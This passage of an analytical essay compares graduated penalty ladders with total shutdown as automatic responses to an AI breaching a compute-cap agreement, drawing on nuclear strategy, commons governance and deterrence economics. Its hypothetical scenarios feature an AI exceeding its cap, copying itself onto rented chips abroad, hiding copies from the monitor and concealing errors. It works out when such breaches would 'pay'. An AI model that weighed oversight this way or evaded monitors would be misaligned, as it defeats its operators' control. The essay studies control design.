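# Graduated or all-or-nothing: automatic responses to an AI's breach of an agreement

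## What are the two ways of answering a breach, and where do they come from?

An automatic response to a breach is a measure that one party to an agreement fixes in advance and that takes effect, without a new decision, once that party detects a violation. Here the parties are humans and a capable AI system. The agreement rests on the idea that an AI with aims of its own may keep to terms that leave it better off than a fight would, provided that breaking them leaves it worse off. Designers can set the penalty in two ways. A response ladder is a series of increasingly severe measures, called rungs, and the response goes higher when breaches are more serious or repeated. An all-or-nothing response is a single drastic measure, the same for every detected breach. The usual candidate is total shutdown, which means stopping every running copy of the AI with no promise of restarting it.

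American nuclear strategists argued over both designs in the 1950s and 1960s. Later, scholars who studied shared pastures, irrigation canals and business regulation arrived at graduated penalties, mostly without reference to the strategists. These scholars had a different kind of offender in mind, so a conclusion from one field does not automatically apply to the other.

### An AI under a computing cap

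Suppose many copies of an AI run in a group of data centres. An agreement lets the AI use up to 10,000 AI chips, partly for work that people assign and partly for its own projects. A monitor reads electricity meters, network traffic and job records, and raises an alarm when its estimate of the AI's chip use exceeds the cap.

A breach is an act by the AI that breaks an agreed term. Running on 10,200 chips for an afternoon is a breach, and so is copying itself onto 40,000 rented chips in another country. An alarm is the monitor's report that a breach has happened. A faulty meter can set off an alarm when there has been no breach (a false positive), and the monitor can miss a well-hidden breach. The alarm triggers the response because it is the only sign of a breach that the humans have.

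Under the all-or-nothing design, any alarm triggers total shutdown. Under a ladder, the first alarm might bring a notice and a demand for an explanation within a day. A second would lower the cap to 8,000 chips for a month. A third would cut the copies off from outside networks and lower the cap to 1,000, and a fourth would bring total shutdown. An alarm about the 40,000 rented chips would go straight to the third rung. The second and third rungs are containing rungs because, unlike the notice, they take away some of the AI's ability to act. Ladders commonly end with the same measure as the all-or-nothing response, as this one does. The disagreement is then about whether anything should come before that measure, and for which breaches.

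### What a response is for

People who disagree about the two designs often have different jobs in mind. A response can deter, incapacitate, correct or signal.

Deterrence works before a breach. The AI stays under the cap because it expects to lose more by exceeding it than the extra chips are worth. If deterrence works perfectly, nobody ever carries out the response. Incapacitation doesn't depend on what the AI expects, because an AI without chips cannot exceed a cap on chips. Correction aims to bring the offender back into compliance while keeping the agreement in place. If the AI had read the cap as excluding idle chips, a notice and an exchange of explanations might be enough. A signal shows the offender, and possibly other AI systems and other companies, that the monitor saw the breach and that the terms are still in force.

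A measure can serve one purpose well and another badly. Total shutdown over 200 surplus chips incapacitates the AI but corrects nothing, since no running copy remains to comply. The notice corrects and signals but removes no chips. Warnings are usually useless for incapacitation but may still help with correction.

### From massive retaliation to the Doomsday Machine

The modern all-or-nothing threat dates from 12 January 1954, when the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, addressed the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. His argument in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles, 1954) was largely about money. Meeting every Soviet or Chinese move with local forces meant being ready to fight in the Arctic, the tropics, Asia and Europe, with old weapons and new. American security efforts already cost more than $50 billion a year, with projected budget deficits of $9 billion for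 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. Dulles wanted the government to depend primarily on a great capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing", much as a town relies on locks and a good police system instead of an armed guard in every home.

The speech is milder than its reputation. Dulles also said that local defence would always be important, and responding by means of one's own choosing leaves room for a response that is neither automatic nor necessarily total. His listeners could not agree on what he had threatened. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (March 1954), a commentary in the Teaching American History archive, recorded that President Eisenhower denied the doctrine was new while Dulles reaffirmed that it was, and that Admiral Radford and his colleagues tried to explain the doctrine but ended up explaining it away. The core idea survived that one very large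 threat can replace many small defences at a fraction of the price. The computing cap has the same appeal, because a single off switch is cheaper to build and easier to describe than a set of calibrated penalties.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its extreme to show what was wrong with it. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), excerpted by Air Force Magazine in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, describes an imaginary device that can destroy all human life, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. The device would go off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil.

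That machine responds only to a direct attack. Kahn then imagined a variant for lesser offences, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The United States would publish a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act, and announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected any violation. This is the closest precursor of the all-or-nothing response to an AI, which has the same design but replaces the Soviet Union with an AI, the criminal code with the computing cap, and the explosion with total shutdown.

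Kahn granted that a Doomsday Machine maximises the chance that deterrence works, but he rejected it because of what happens when deterrence fails. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable, according to the list reproduced in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of his writings. The machine is not controllable. It kills too many people, and does so "too automatically", with no room for anyone to intervene. Kahn had two further objections to the version with the published code. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and the two codes would clash because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to have one. Building the machine would also be about the most provocative act possible, short of an attack.

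The complaint about scale mostly does not carry over to an AI. Switching off an AI may be very expensive for the people who depend on it, but it does not kill the people who made the threat. The complaint about automaticity does carry over, because when a machine acts on a mistaken alarm, nobody can notice the mistake in time. Kahn called coding errors an important technical consideration but set them aside.

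Stanley Kubrick borrowed the device for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and added a different flaw by keeping it secret. The film's Soviet leader installs the machine before telling the world about it, and a rogue American commander sets it off, as Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls in an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. A response cannot deter the other side if they don't know about it, though it can still incapacitate or punish them.

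### Flexible response

The retreat from massive retaliation began with concern about how to deter small provocations. *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning student essay on escalation by Lo, Ng and Lo, says the Kennedy administration doubted that a nuclear threat would deter minor Soviet incursions and worried most about its lack of options if the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* of 28 March 1961, Kennedy reported that he had ordered a reappraisal of the entire defence strategy. Time magazine judged that the administration meant to abandon what was left of the Dulles doctrine of answering limited attacks with massive retaliation, although the nuclear threat remained the "kingpin" of NATO.

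NATO did not adopt the new concept until 12 December 1967, as its Military Committee's report of January 1968 records. Macintyre, in *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of 'flexible response'*, explains part of the delay. Soviet nuclear parity had weakened the American guarantee, but the West Germans found it hard to contemplate either a failure of deterrence or a conventional battle on their own territory. The final text was a compromise. A later NATO planning document lists three responses: direct defence, deliberate escalation and general nuclear response. Commanders were to use one or more, depending on the size and scope of the aggression.

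So flexible response kept the drastic measure and added lesser ones beneath it. Lo and colleagues describe these options as rungs on a ladder. Under massive retaliation, the United States had removed the rung of conventional war by cutting budgets and declaring publicly that it would not fight that way. Kennedy's government restored it by buying airlift and modern equipment and by changing what it said. On this account, a rung exists only if someone has paid for the means to use it and the other side knows about it. The operators in the running example cannot lower the cap to 8,000 chips unless somebody has built controls that switch off chips selectively. If the only control is a master switch, the response is all-or-nothing whatever the written agreement provides.

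### Kahn's ladder

By 1965 Kahn had a constructive alternative to the Doomsday Machine. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came between the two books, and an article in the British magazine Prospect suggests it had shown that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on. Kahn's *On Escalation* arranges the possible steps between a diplomatic quarrel and an uncontrolled nuclear war on a ladder of 44 rungs. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups, and the character of the conflict changes sharply at each threshold. In Kahn's labels, "central" refers to war on the superpowers' own homelands.

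| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war as a demonstration (21) | Central sanctuary |
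| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks on property (28) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Formal declaration of general war (32) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

In Kahn's account, a state escalates because it hopes its rival will find the added risk too great and give way. He called this a competition in risk-taking. The rival may escalate too, which leads to the idea of escalation dominance. A side has full dominance when it can prevail at every rung of the escalation ladder, so that its opponent gains nothing by going higher.

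The thresholds matter more than the number of rungs. Kahn also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each with a range of options of varying intensity, in a passage quoted on the Baloogan Campaign Wiki's page *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. Moving about on one floor changes little. Daniel Post of the US Naval War College told Prospect that in the war in Ukraine, more air sorties would hardly be escalation, whereas Russian strikes on NATO supply dumps outside Ukraine would take the conflict to a new level. In the computing case, lowering the cap from 8,000 chips to 7,000 looks like a move within a floor, and cutting every copy off from outside networks like a change of floor.

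Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator", a list of options that helps planners imagine how a crisis might grow or shrink. He did not mean it as a forecast, and in a passage that Wohlstetter quotes he stressed that none of the paths up it is inevitable. He thought two powers would rarely climb the ladder methodically, and that background conditions could make them skip rungs. He spent a chapter of the book on the metaphor's defects.

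The war in Ukraine offers a rough test of Kahn's ladder. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) compared the first eight months of the war with the ladder and found that events followed it closely, with a handful of rungs skipped or late. For example, Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only on the day Russia launched a large conventional war (rung 12). The article presents this as support for Kahn, but the support is fairly weak, because a ladder whose users may skip and reorder the rungs can fit almost any sequence of events.

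Critics have challenged a deeper assumption, that both sides see the same ladder. Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, objects that the theory relied heavily on rational choice and assumed Soviet planners would respect its rungs, which turned out after the Cold War to be badly mistaken. Kahn had seen some of the difficulty. Prospect notes that he drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder, which differed worryingly from his American one. The historian Lawrence Freedman tells the magazine that the ladder is "too neat" and can badly mislead people who detach it from Kahn's explanations.

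### Graduated penalties inside a community

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom came to graduated responses by studying communities that had managed common pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation works for generations without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight design principles she found in the long-lasting cases, and one is graduated sanctions. Other members, or officials who answer to the members, are likely to penalise a rule-breaker according to the seriousness and context of the offence. A first offence typically draws a light penalty, sometimes a token one.

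Her explanation has little to do with fear. Most members, she argued, are willing to follow the rules as long as they see that most others do. A small fine tells the offender that somebody noticed, and it tells everyone else that the rule is alive. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a desperate week may pay it and go on cooperating, whereas a ruinous fine would breed resentment and make the next violation more likely. Of the four jobs, then, the low rungs of Ostrom's ladder mainly correct and signal. (Whether light first penalties help such communities to survive, or merely happen to be found in those that do, is a separate matter of evidence.)

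Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite applied a similar idea to business regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. The layers narrow towards the top because a regulator should need the harsher measures less often. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate and moves back down when it reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that persuasion works partly because firms know the regulator can resort to the measures at the top. Unlike a fine, revocation incapacitates the firm by putting it out of the business, which makes it the measure in the pyramid closest to total shutdown.

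### Rival or member?

Kahn's ladder describes a conflict between two rivals with no authority over them. Either can make the next move, and each escalation tests the other side's resolve. Ostrom's ladder describes how a community penalizes one of its own members, who does not penalize the community in return. The offender usually had some say in the rule and wants to keep using the shared resource, such as an irrigation canal. A regulated firm falls somewhere between the two, since it can respond by suing or lobbying but cannot impose the same kind of penalty on the regulator.

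An AI under an agreement fits none of these models well. The computing cap resembles the commons in that the terms are known, the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, and formally only the humans can impose penalties. But the AI may have had no say in the terms and may not value belonging to anything. If it is capable enough, it can also take countermeasures. For example, an AI that can copy itself onto 40,000 rented chips abroad can treat the loss of 2,000 chips at home as the start of a negotiation.

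All these models except the Doomsday Machine, which is all-or-nothing, also leave a good deal to human judgement. Graduated responses that run automatically have few precedents, though penalty points on a driving licence come close. Ostrom's officials could take account of a bad harvest or a broken sluice gate, but an automatic system can do so only if its designers anticipated such circumstances and wrote them into the rules.

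Kahn believed that which threat works best depends on the kind of offender. In a remark that Wohlstetter reproduces, he suggested that the certainty of a small punishment may deter a criminal better than a small risk of utter destruction, while the reverse may be true for a nation. It is unclear how to classify an AI in these terms, and the answer could change during an agreement as the system gains abilities it lacked when the two sides settled the terms.

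## Which threat deters better if every threat is believed?

Two assumptions reduce the comparison of the designs to simple arithmetic. The monitor may miss a real breach but never raises a false alarm, and the AI is certain that the announced response will follow every alarm. Neither assumption is realistic, but together they isolate how the size of a penalty affects the AI's choice.

### When a breach pays

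The standard account of that choice comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. For an AI that cares only about average outcomes, the rule is short. Let g be what the AI gains from a breach, p the probability that the monitor detects it, and F the loss that the response inflicts. The threat deters the breach if

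g < p × F

If some extra chips are worth 6 to the AI and the monitor catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 12. This assumes the AI keeps its gain even when caught, as with a finished computation or a copy already running abroad. If the response also takes the gain away, the condition becomes (1 − p) × g < p × F, and a penalty of just over 6 is enough.

Doubling F makes up for halving p in this formula, so a harsher penalty can substitute for detection. Detection is expensive, as Becker pointed out, so the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines a tiny chance of capture with an enormous penalty. Dulles wanted a similar saving. Becker saw something like this policy in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few criminals and punished those few severely.

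Harsher threats let an AI's operators reduce monitoring only so far, because they cannot threaten anything worse than total shutdown. Suppose the AI values its future operation, which shutdown would end, at 19, and the monitor catches half of all breaches. The expected loss from a breach is then 9.5, so a breach worth 12 to the AI is still worthwhile. To deter it, the operators would have to raise the detection rate above 12/19, or about 63%.

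The AI's attitude to risk affects whether a more severe penalty or a higher chance of detection deters it better. The AI loses 4.75 on average under either shutdown with a 25% chance of detection or a penalty half as heavy with a 50% chance. Shutdown deters better if the AI dislikes risk, and the lighter, more likely penalty deters better if it likes risk. Judges commonly believe, as Kahn suggested, that certainty deters criminals better than severity does. Becker inferred that if the judges are right, criminals on balance like risk. An AI's attitude would depend on its aims and training, so designers cannot assume that the judges' rule applies to it.

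*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. The AI can buy zinc from the people who own it or steal it. If a government can credibly threaten to punish theft with fines, caps on electricity and computing power, or loss of internet access, buying becomes the better option, and the AI obeys the law without having to care about people. This works only if people are strong enough to impose the sanctions.

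*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) also draws on Becker's calculation, but its penalties are training updates that make misconduct less likely. These updates can change an AI that never thinks about them, whereas a threat of shutdown only affects an AI that looks ahead. F must also measure the loss of something the AI wants, because AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes.

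### Marginal deterrence

Becker's condition covers one offence at a time, but an AI that is going to exceed its cap also chooses by how much. Stigler (1974; first published 1970) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that this choice limits how harsh penalties for lesser offences should be. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. If the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, it gives an assailant no reason to stop short of murder. Both cases lack marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that keeps an offender from choosing a worse offence over a lesser one.

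An AI that has decided to breach will prefer the small breach to the large one if

extra gain from the large breach < extra expected penalty for the large breach

Under the all-or-nothing response, F is the same for a small breach and a large one. If the monitor is equally likely to catch either, the right-hand side is zero, and the large breach is more attractive if it offers any additional gain.

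Stigler concluded that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net gain. An expected penalty depends on the chance of detection, and he thought the state would pursue larger crimes more tenaciously. A single penalty can therefore deter large breaches somewhat more than small ones if large breaches are easier to catch.

In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), Steven Shavell showed that graduated sanctions are the better policy when one general level of enforcement gives every act the same chance of detection, because they steer offenders who aren't deterred towards less harmful acts. When the enforcer can set its effort separately for each act, the optimal sanctions are equal. A monitor that reads the electricity meters of the AI's own data centres is closer to general enforcement. If the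 operators also pay investigators to look for copies on rented chips abroad, that effort is specific to the worst breach and weakens the case for graduated sanctions.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied offenders who choose how far to take a harmful activity. They found that among the less harmful acts, expected penalties should rise more slowly than harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For the computing cap, that might mean that exceeding it by up to 50 chips triggers no response.

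### A small breach and a large one

Suppose again that the AI values its future operation at 19 and that the monitor catches half of all breaches, whatever their size. The all-or-nothing response shuts the AI down for every detected breach, so the expected penalty for any breach is 9.5. The ladder shuts it down only for large breaches and imposes half that penalty for small ones, so the expected penalty for a small breach is 4.75. The AI commits at most one breach and keeps what it gains. The table shows its gain minus the expected penalty.

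| Gain from small / large breach | Response | Net, small breach | Net, large breach | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 12 | All-or-nothing | 0.5 | 2.5 | Large breach |
| 10 / 12 | Ladder | 5.25 | 2.5 | Small breach |
| 6 / 8 | All-or-nothing | −3.5 | −1.5 | No breach |
| 6 / 8 | Ladder | 1.25 | −1.5 | Small breach |

An all-or-nothing response deters more first breaches, while a graduated response limits how severe a breach becomes. The same pattern holds for other gains, as long as the large breach is worth 2 more to the AI than the small one. If the small breach is worth less than 4.75, both responses deter both breaches. Between 4.75 and 7.5, only the all-or-nothing response does. Above 7.5, the AI commits the large breach under the all-or-nothing response and the small one under the graduated response.

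Designers will rarely know how tempted the AI is. Suppose they think its gains from a small and a large breach are either 10 and 12 or 6 and 8. The ladder leads to a small breach in either case, while the all-or-nothing response leads to a large breach if the gains are high and to none if they are low. If a large breach does 20 times as much harm as a small one, the all-or-nothing response does less harm on average only when the chance of high gains is below 1 in 20. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold is 1 in 2. So the choice depends on how much worse the large breach is and how likely the AI's temptation is to exceed the strongest available threat.

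Part of the ladder's weakness comes from setting the lower penalty at half. A penalty of 14 for small breaches gives the AI an expected loss of 7. When the small breach gains the AI 6 and the large one 8, that penalty deters the small breach, and shutdown still deters the large one. When the gains are 10 and 12, the small breach nets 3 and the large one 2.5, so the AI still chooses the small one. Any lower penalty between 12 and 15 gives the better result in both cases. The all-or-nothing response keeps a small advantage over a ladder with a lower penalty of 14, because only all-or-nothing deters an AI whose small breach is worth between 7 and 7.5. A steep ladder gets most of the deterrence of a single drastic penalty, provided the designers can estimate the gains well enough to set the lower penalty.

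A light lower penalty in effect permits the breach, because the penalty averages 4.75 and the breach is worth 6 to the AI. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a similar result from a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which late pickups at some daycare centres increased after the centres introduced a fine, because parents took the fine as a price. That is worse than any result in the table, where a light penalty never makes a breach more attractive than no penalty would.

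The example also assumes that the monitor catches large and small breaches equally often. If it still catches half of small breaches but more than about 61% of large ones, an AI with gains of 10 and 12 chooses the small breach even under the all-or-nothing response. But if the large breach consists of hiding copies abroad and the monitor catches only 30% of such breaches, the expected loss from shutdown is 5.7 and the large breach nets 6.3. This is more than the 5.25 from a small breach under the half-penalty ladder, so neither design prevents the large breach. In this case, the operators need better monitoring more than a different schedule of penalties.

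### Grim trigger and patience

The value of 19 can come from a continuing relationship. Suppose each period of operation under the agreement is worth 1 to the AI, and that it values each period at 95% of the one before, a discount factor of 0.95. This may reflect impatience, or a 5% chance in each period that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason. Everything from the next period onwards is then worth 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future is worth only 4, and a 50% chance of shutdown is an expected loss of 2. An AI that expects its operators to replace it soon will be hard to deter under either design.

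Game theorists study such threats in repeated games, where the same players face the same choice again and again. A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then never cooperates again. If the monitor could err, a false alarm would also end cooperation permanently. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2 per period, defecting against a cooperator gives 3 once, and mutual defection gives 1 per period. With discount factor δ, cooperation is worth 2 / (1 − δ), while defection is worth 3 now plus δ / (1 − δ) afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

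*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example with the same threshold. In any equilibrium below 1/2, the players defect in every period, but permanent cooperation becomes possible at 1/2.

The folk theorem generalises this result. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can force on them. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than their floor. In the simplest proof, the others hold a defector to that floor for ever, so the future loss outweighs any momentary gain.

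Punishment doesn't always have to last forever. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, proved a version of the folk theorem for players who do not discount the future. In those proofs, the other players punish a defector only long enough to cancel the gain, then resume cooperation. For two players who do discount the future, Fudenberg and Maskin used a punishment that lasts a set number of periods.

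The same is true of the computing cap. An AI that is switched off for 20 periods and then restored loses about 12.2, which is enough to deter a breach worth 6 when the monitor catches half of all breaches. A shutdown of about 26 periods would impose the penalty of 14. A permanent shutdown is necessary only to deter breaches worth close to 9.5.

### The case for the harshest credible punishment

When players are less patient, severity matters more, and the all-or-nothing response gets its best theoretical support. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) proved that one punishment per player is enough, whatever that player did. The worst credible punishment deters any breach that a milder one would, so using it for every breach sustains any pattern of cooperation that a more elaborate schedule could. In his words, there is no need to "make the punishment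 fit the crime". If a player resists the punishment, the others may only need to restart it.

In this setting a severe punishment has no downside, because the players foresee it and never trigger it. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), which summarises his earlier work on collusion between firms, explains that how far firms can collude depends on how severe a punishment they can credibly threaten. A harsher threat similarly allows a stricter agreement with an AI. In the worked example, a rule against small overruns worth 6 to the AI holds under the all-or-nothing response but fails under the half-penalty ladder.

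Abreu and Stigler reach different conclusions because Abreu's theorem is about agreements that every player has reason to keep, while Stigler was concerned with people who offend despite the threat and still choose how badly. Designers can follow Abreu if they are sure that shutdown outweighs every temptation. Stigler's argument applies if some temptation might outweigh shutdown, as when the gains are 10 and 12.

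The theorem also gives only limited support to total shutdown. It favours the same punishment for every breach, as severe as the players can credibly threaten, but that punishment need not be permanent. The two-phase punishments central to Abreu's work on collusion begin with a harsh phase and then return to cooperation, and the prospect of returning gives the players a reason to go through with the harsh phase. Unlike total shutdown, a fixed suspension with a promised restart has this structure.

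Abreu's result also assumes that players act simultaneously in each period, so a response to a breach has to wait until the next period. Mailath, Nocke and White (2015), in *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, showed that the result can fail when the other side can respond within the same period and the players are impatient. One of their examples has two periods and can be read as a firm deciding whether to enter a market.

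If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 11. If it enters with product M, the incumbent can acquiesce or fight. Acquiescing gives each firm 6, while fighting gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 5. If the entrant enters with product R, the incumbent cannot fight and each firm earns 3. In the second period, both firms earn the same amount, either 6, 4 or 2 each, depending on how they coordinate.

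To keep the entrant out, the firms plan to earn 6 each in the second period if it stays out. Cutting that to 2 costs the entrant 4, which is less than the 6 it gains from entering with M unopposed. The incumbent therefore has to fight M at once, which costs it 1, and it will do so only if fighting leads to a better second period than acquiescing, say 4 instead of 2. But a second period worth 4 would not deter R, because the entrant would earn 3 + 4 = 7 in total, against 6 for staying out. So R has to lead to 2, while M followed by a fight leads to 4. The punishment has to depend on the deviation because the firms share the second period's losses, so punishing the entrant also hurts the incumbent.

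Operators who have an agreement with an AI might catch it while it is still moving onto rented chips and cut the connection, at some loss to themselves. They would also lose the AI's work in any shutdown that followed. In that situation, even impatient players who believe every threat may need different penalties for different breaches.

### After an accidental breach

A penalty can prevent only breaches that the AI chooses. Suppose a scheduling error puts the AI on 10,200 chips and it notices an hour later. This is a real breach, so an alarm would be correct. The AI can stop and report the error, stop and say nothing, or take the opportunity to go further.

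The all-or-nothing response worked best with gains of 6 and 8, where it deterred both breaches. After the accidental small breach, however, the AI already faces a 50% chance of shutdown. Suppose it can turn the small breach into the large one for an additional gain of 2, with the same chance of being caught. Going further adds no expected penalty, so the AI commits the large breach. Under the half-penalty ladder, going further adds 4.75 to the expected penalty, so the AI has reason to stop. If an alarm has already sounded and shutdown is certain but not yet complete, the all-or-nothing response has no deterrent effect left.

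The all-or-nothing response also discourages the AI from reporting the error. If every report counts as detection, reporting raises the chance of shutdown from 50% to 100%. A ladder can include a lighter penalty for breaches the AI reports itself. If the expected penalty for a small breach is 4.75 when unreported and the certain penalty is 4.5 when reported, the AI does slightly better by reporting, and the operators learn about the scheduling error. Deliberate small breaches are still penalized almost as heavily as before.

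A drastic penalty may help prevent accidents, because an AI that risks shutdown for any overrun has reason to stay well below the cap and check its schedules carefully. The drawback is that chips sit idle, including chips that people wanted it to use. Stigler argued that heavy punishment is unnecessary for some first-time offenders, because they offended almost by accident and are very unlikely to do it again, however light the punishment.

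Graduated responses have the same problem at the highest level. An AI that expects total shutdown for a large breach loses nothing more by making the breach larger. Graduated responses reach that point only at larger breaches, which helps most if the breaches below it are much less harmful than those above.

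## What have strict and graduated penalties achieved among people?

The calculations so far assume an offender who compares a gain with an expected loss. People also break rules because they are desperate, and keep them because their neighbours do. Field studies, computer models, laboratory games and court trials give some idea of how penalties affect such people. Few of them compare graduated penalties with anything as drastic as total shutdown. More often the comparison is with moderate fixed fines or unenforced rules.

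### Penalties in village commons

Villages in rural Japan had a long series of escalating penalties for people who took more than their share from common land, according to *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which draws on research by McKean. Young men patrolled the land on horseback every day. Offenders they caught lost the harvest, and got their tools and horse back only after apologising and paying a fine in cash or sake. If the offence was serious or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of the household or the temple priest had to apologise as well and offer a larger fine. The next penalty was ostracism, which was social at first and extended to economic dealings if the offender showed no remorse. The last was banishment, which for a household that lived off the commons was about as final as total shutdown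 would be for an AI.

The patrols also kept quiet about some offences, such as when people stole out of desperation or when the village head had set the opening day too late for people to cut poles for their vegetables. During the Depression of the 1930s, the village of Yamanaka tolerated widespread rule-breaking, but the offenders still tried to restrain themselves for the sake of the land.

In Kottapalle, a village in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, an animal's owner paid a fine of about a day's field wages if guards caught it straying at night. People who broke the water rules paid much more. The village council paid its field guards less than a labourer's daily wage but let them keep the small fines, which gave them a reason to catch offenders.

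Penalties did not make offences rare, even where the commons survived. Agrawal's study of six villages in the hills of Uttar Pradesh, also in FAO's survey, found that villagers routinely grazed animals, cut fodder and sometimes felled trees against the rules, despite guards and fines. The village councils often waived fines, even for repeat offenders, in return for a written or public apology. Yet three of the six forests were in good or excellent condition, and villages that put more into enforcement were more likely to protect their forest. A forest can survive many small thefts, and an agreement with an AI can likewise survive many afternoons at 10,200 chips, though perhaps not one successful copy abroad.

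Monitoring made a large difference. In Tang's sample of irrigation systems, mostly in Asia, farmers routinely followed the rules in 13 of the 14 farmer-owned systems with guards, but in only 5 of the 11 without. Guards achieved less in government-owned systems, where they were also less likely to penalise anyone. The comparison is rough because Tang did not control for system size.

### Do commons need graduated penalties?

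Ostrom listed graduated sanctions among the features of long-lasting commons, but she did not show that they made the commons last. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 77 later cases and recorded which of her principles each community met and whether it managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on at least one principle, so the totals below differ.

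| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who belong or answer to the community | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |

Communities with graduated penalties did better, but success was much more strongly linked to having accountable monitors. The figures also can't show that graduated penalties work better than uniform ones, because a community without graduated penalties may have punished every offence alike or punished nobody.

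Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community-managed forests in India, in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The study concluded that villagers hired guards and imposed fines because the forests were already in poor condition. Graduated penalties also do little if they exist only in writing. Three communities in Maharashtra had such penalties in their rules, and only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well.

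Older records further weaken the case for graduated penalties. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, whose records span on average about 330, 240 and 150 years respectively. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried any penalty, against 79% of the English ones. Graduated penalties made up 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and none in England. All of these commons lasted a long time, so graduated penalties are evidently not necessary for survival. The study has no comparison group of commons that collapsed early, so it can't show whether graduated penalties helped the few commons that had them.

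The Dutch penalties rose fairly steeply over a few steps. In Exel in 1621, commoners who kept too many sheep paid 6 stuivers per extra sheep for a first offence, so even a first fine depended on the size of the offence. They paid double for a second offence and faced a further penalty for a third. In Raalterwoold in 1806, the fine for collecting manure was 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for every later one. In Coevorden in 1617, a person who put unbranded animals on the common paid 1 daalder, then another if the animals were still unbranded eight days after a warning, and then lost the animals. About a quarter of Coevorden's graduated penalties dealt with unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses and neglected fences and ditches, all of which were immediate threats to crops or livestock.

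Penalties that did not rise with repeat offences could still be mild. Raalterwoold's rule of 1704 set a fine of 2 gold guilders each time someone grazed sheep or cut sods inside the boundary markers. Spanish commons often varied the penalty by the circumstances of the offence or the status of the offender, rather than imposing a single drastic penalty for everything.

De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch and Spanish commoners needed fewer penalties because they had more say in their rules than commoners in England, where manor courts had more control. If so, an AI that had no part in drafting the computing cap is like the English commoners, and its operators should expect to rely more on penalties.

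### Fixed neighbours and random partners

Researchers can compare the two designs more directly in computer models. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) simulated 2,500 players who contribute to a common fund in groups of four. In the main runs, the fund triples all contributions and splits the result equally among the group, so a player gets back only three quarters of each unit they contribute and is tempted to give nothing.

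Players can then give up part of their score to punish each other, and the target loses ten times as much. A strict punisher inflicts the full penalty on anyone who contributes less than a threshold, and almost none on anyone above it. A graduated punisher's penalty shrinks gradually as the target's contribution rises. Players with low scores die more often. The offspring of other players replace them and inherit their parents' habits of contributing and punishing, with occasional small changes. Shimao and Nakamaru ran this simulation for a million generations, 50 times for each setting.

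Strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when players interacted with the same neighbours on a grid, but less when they met partners drawn at random from the whole population.

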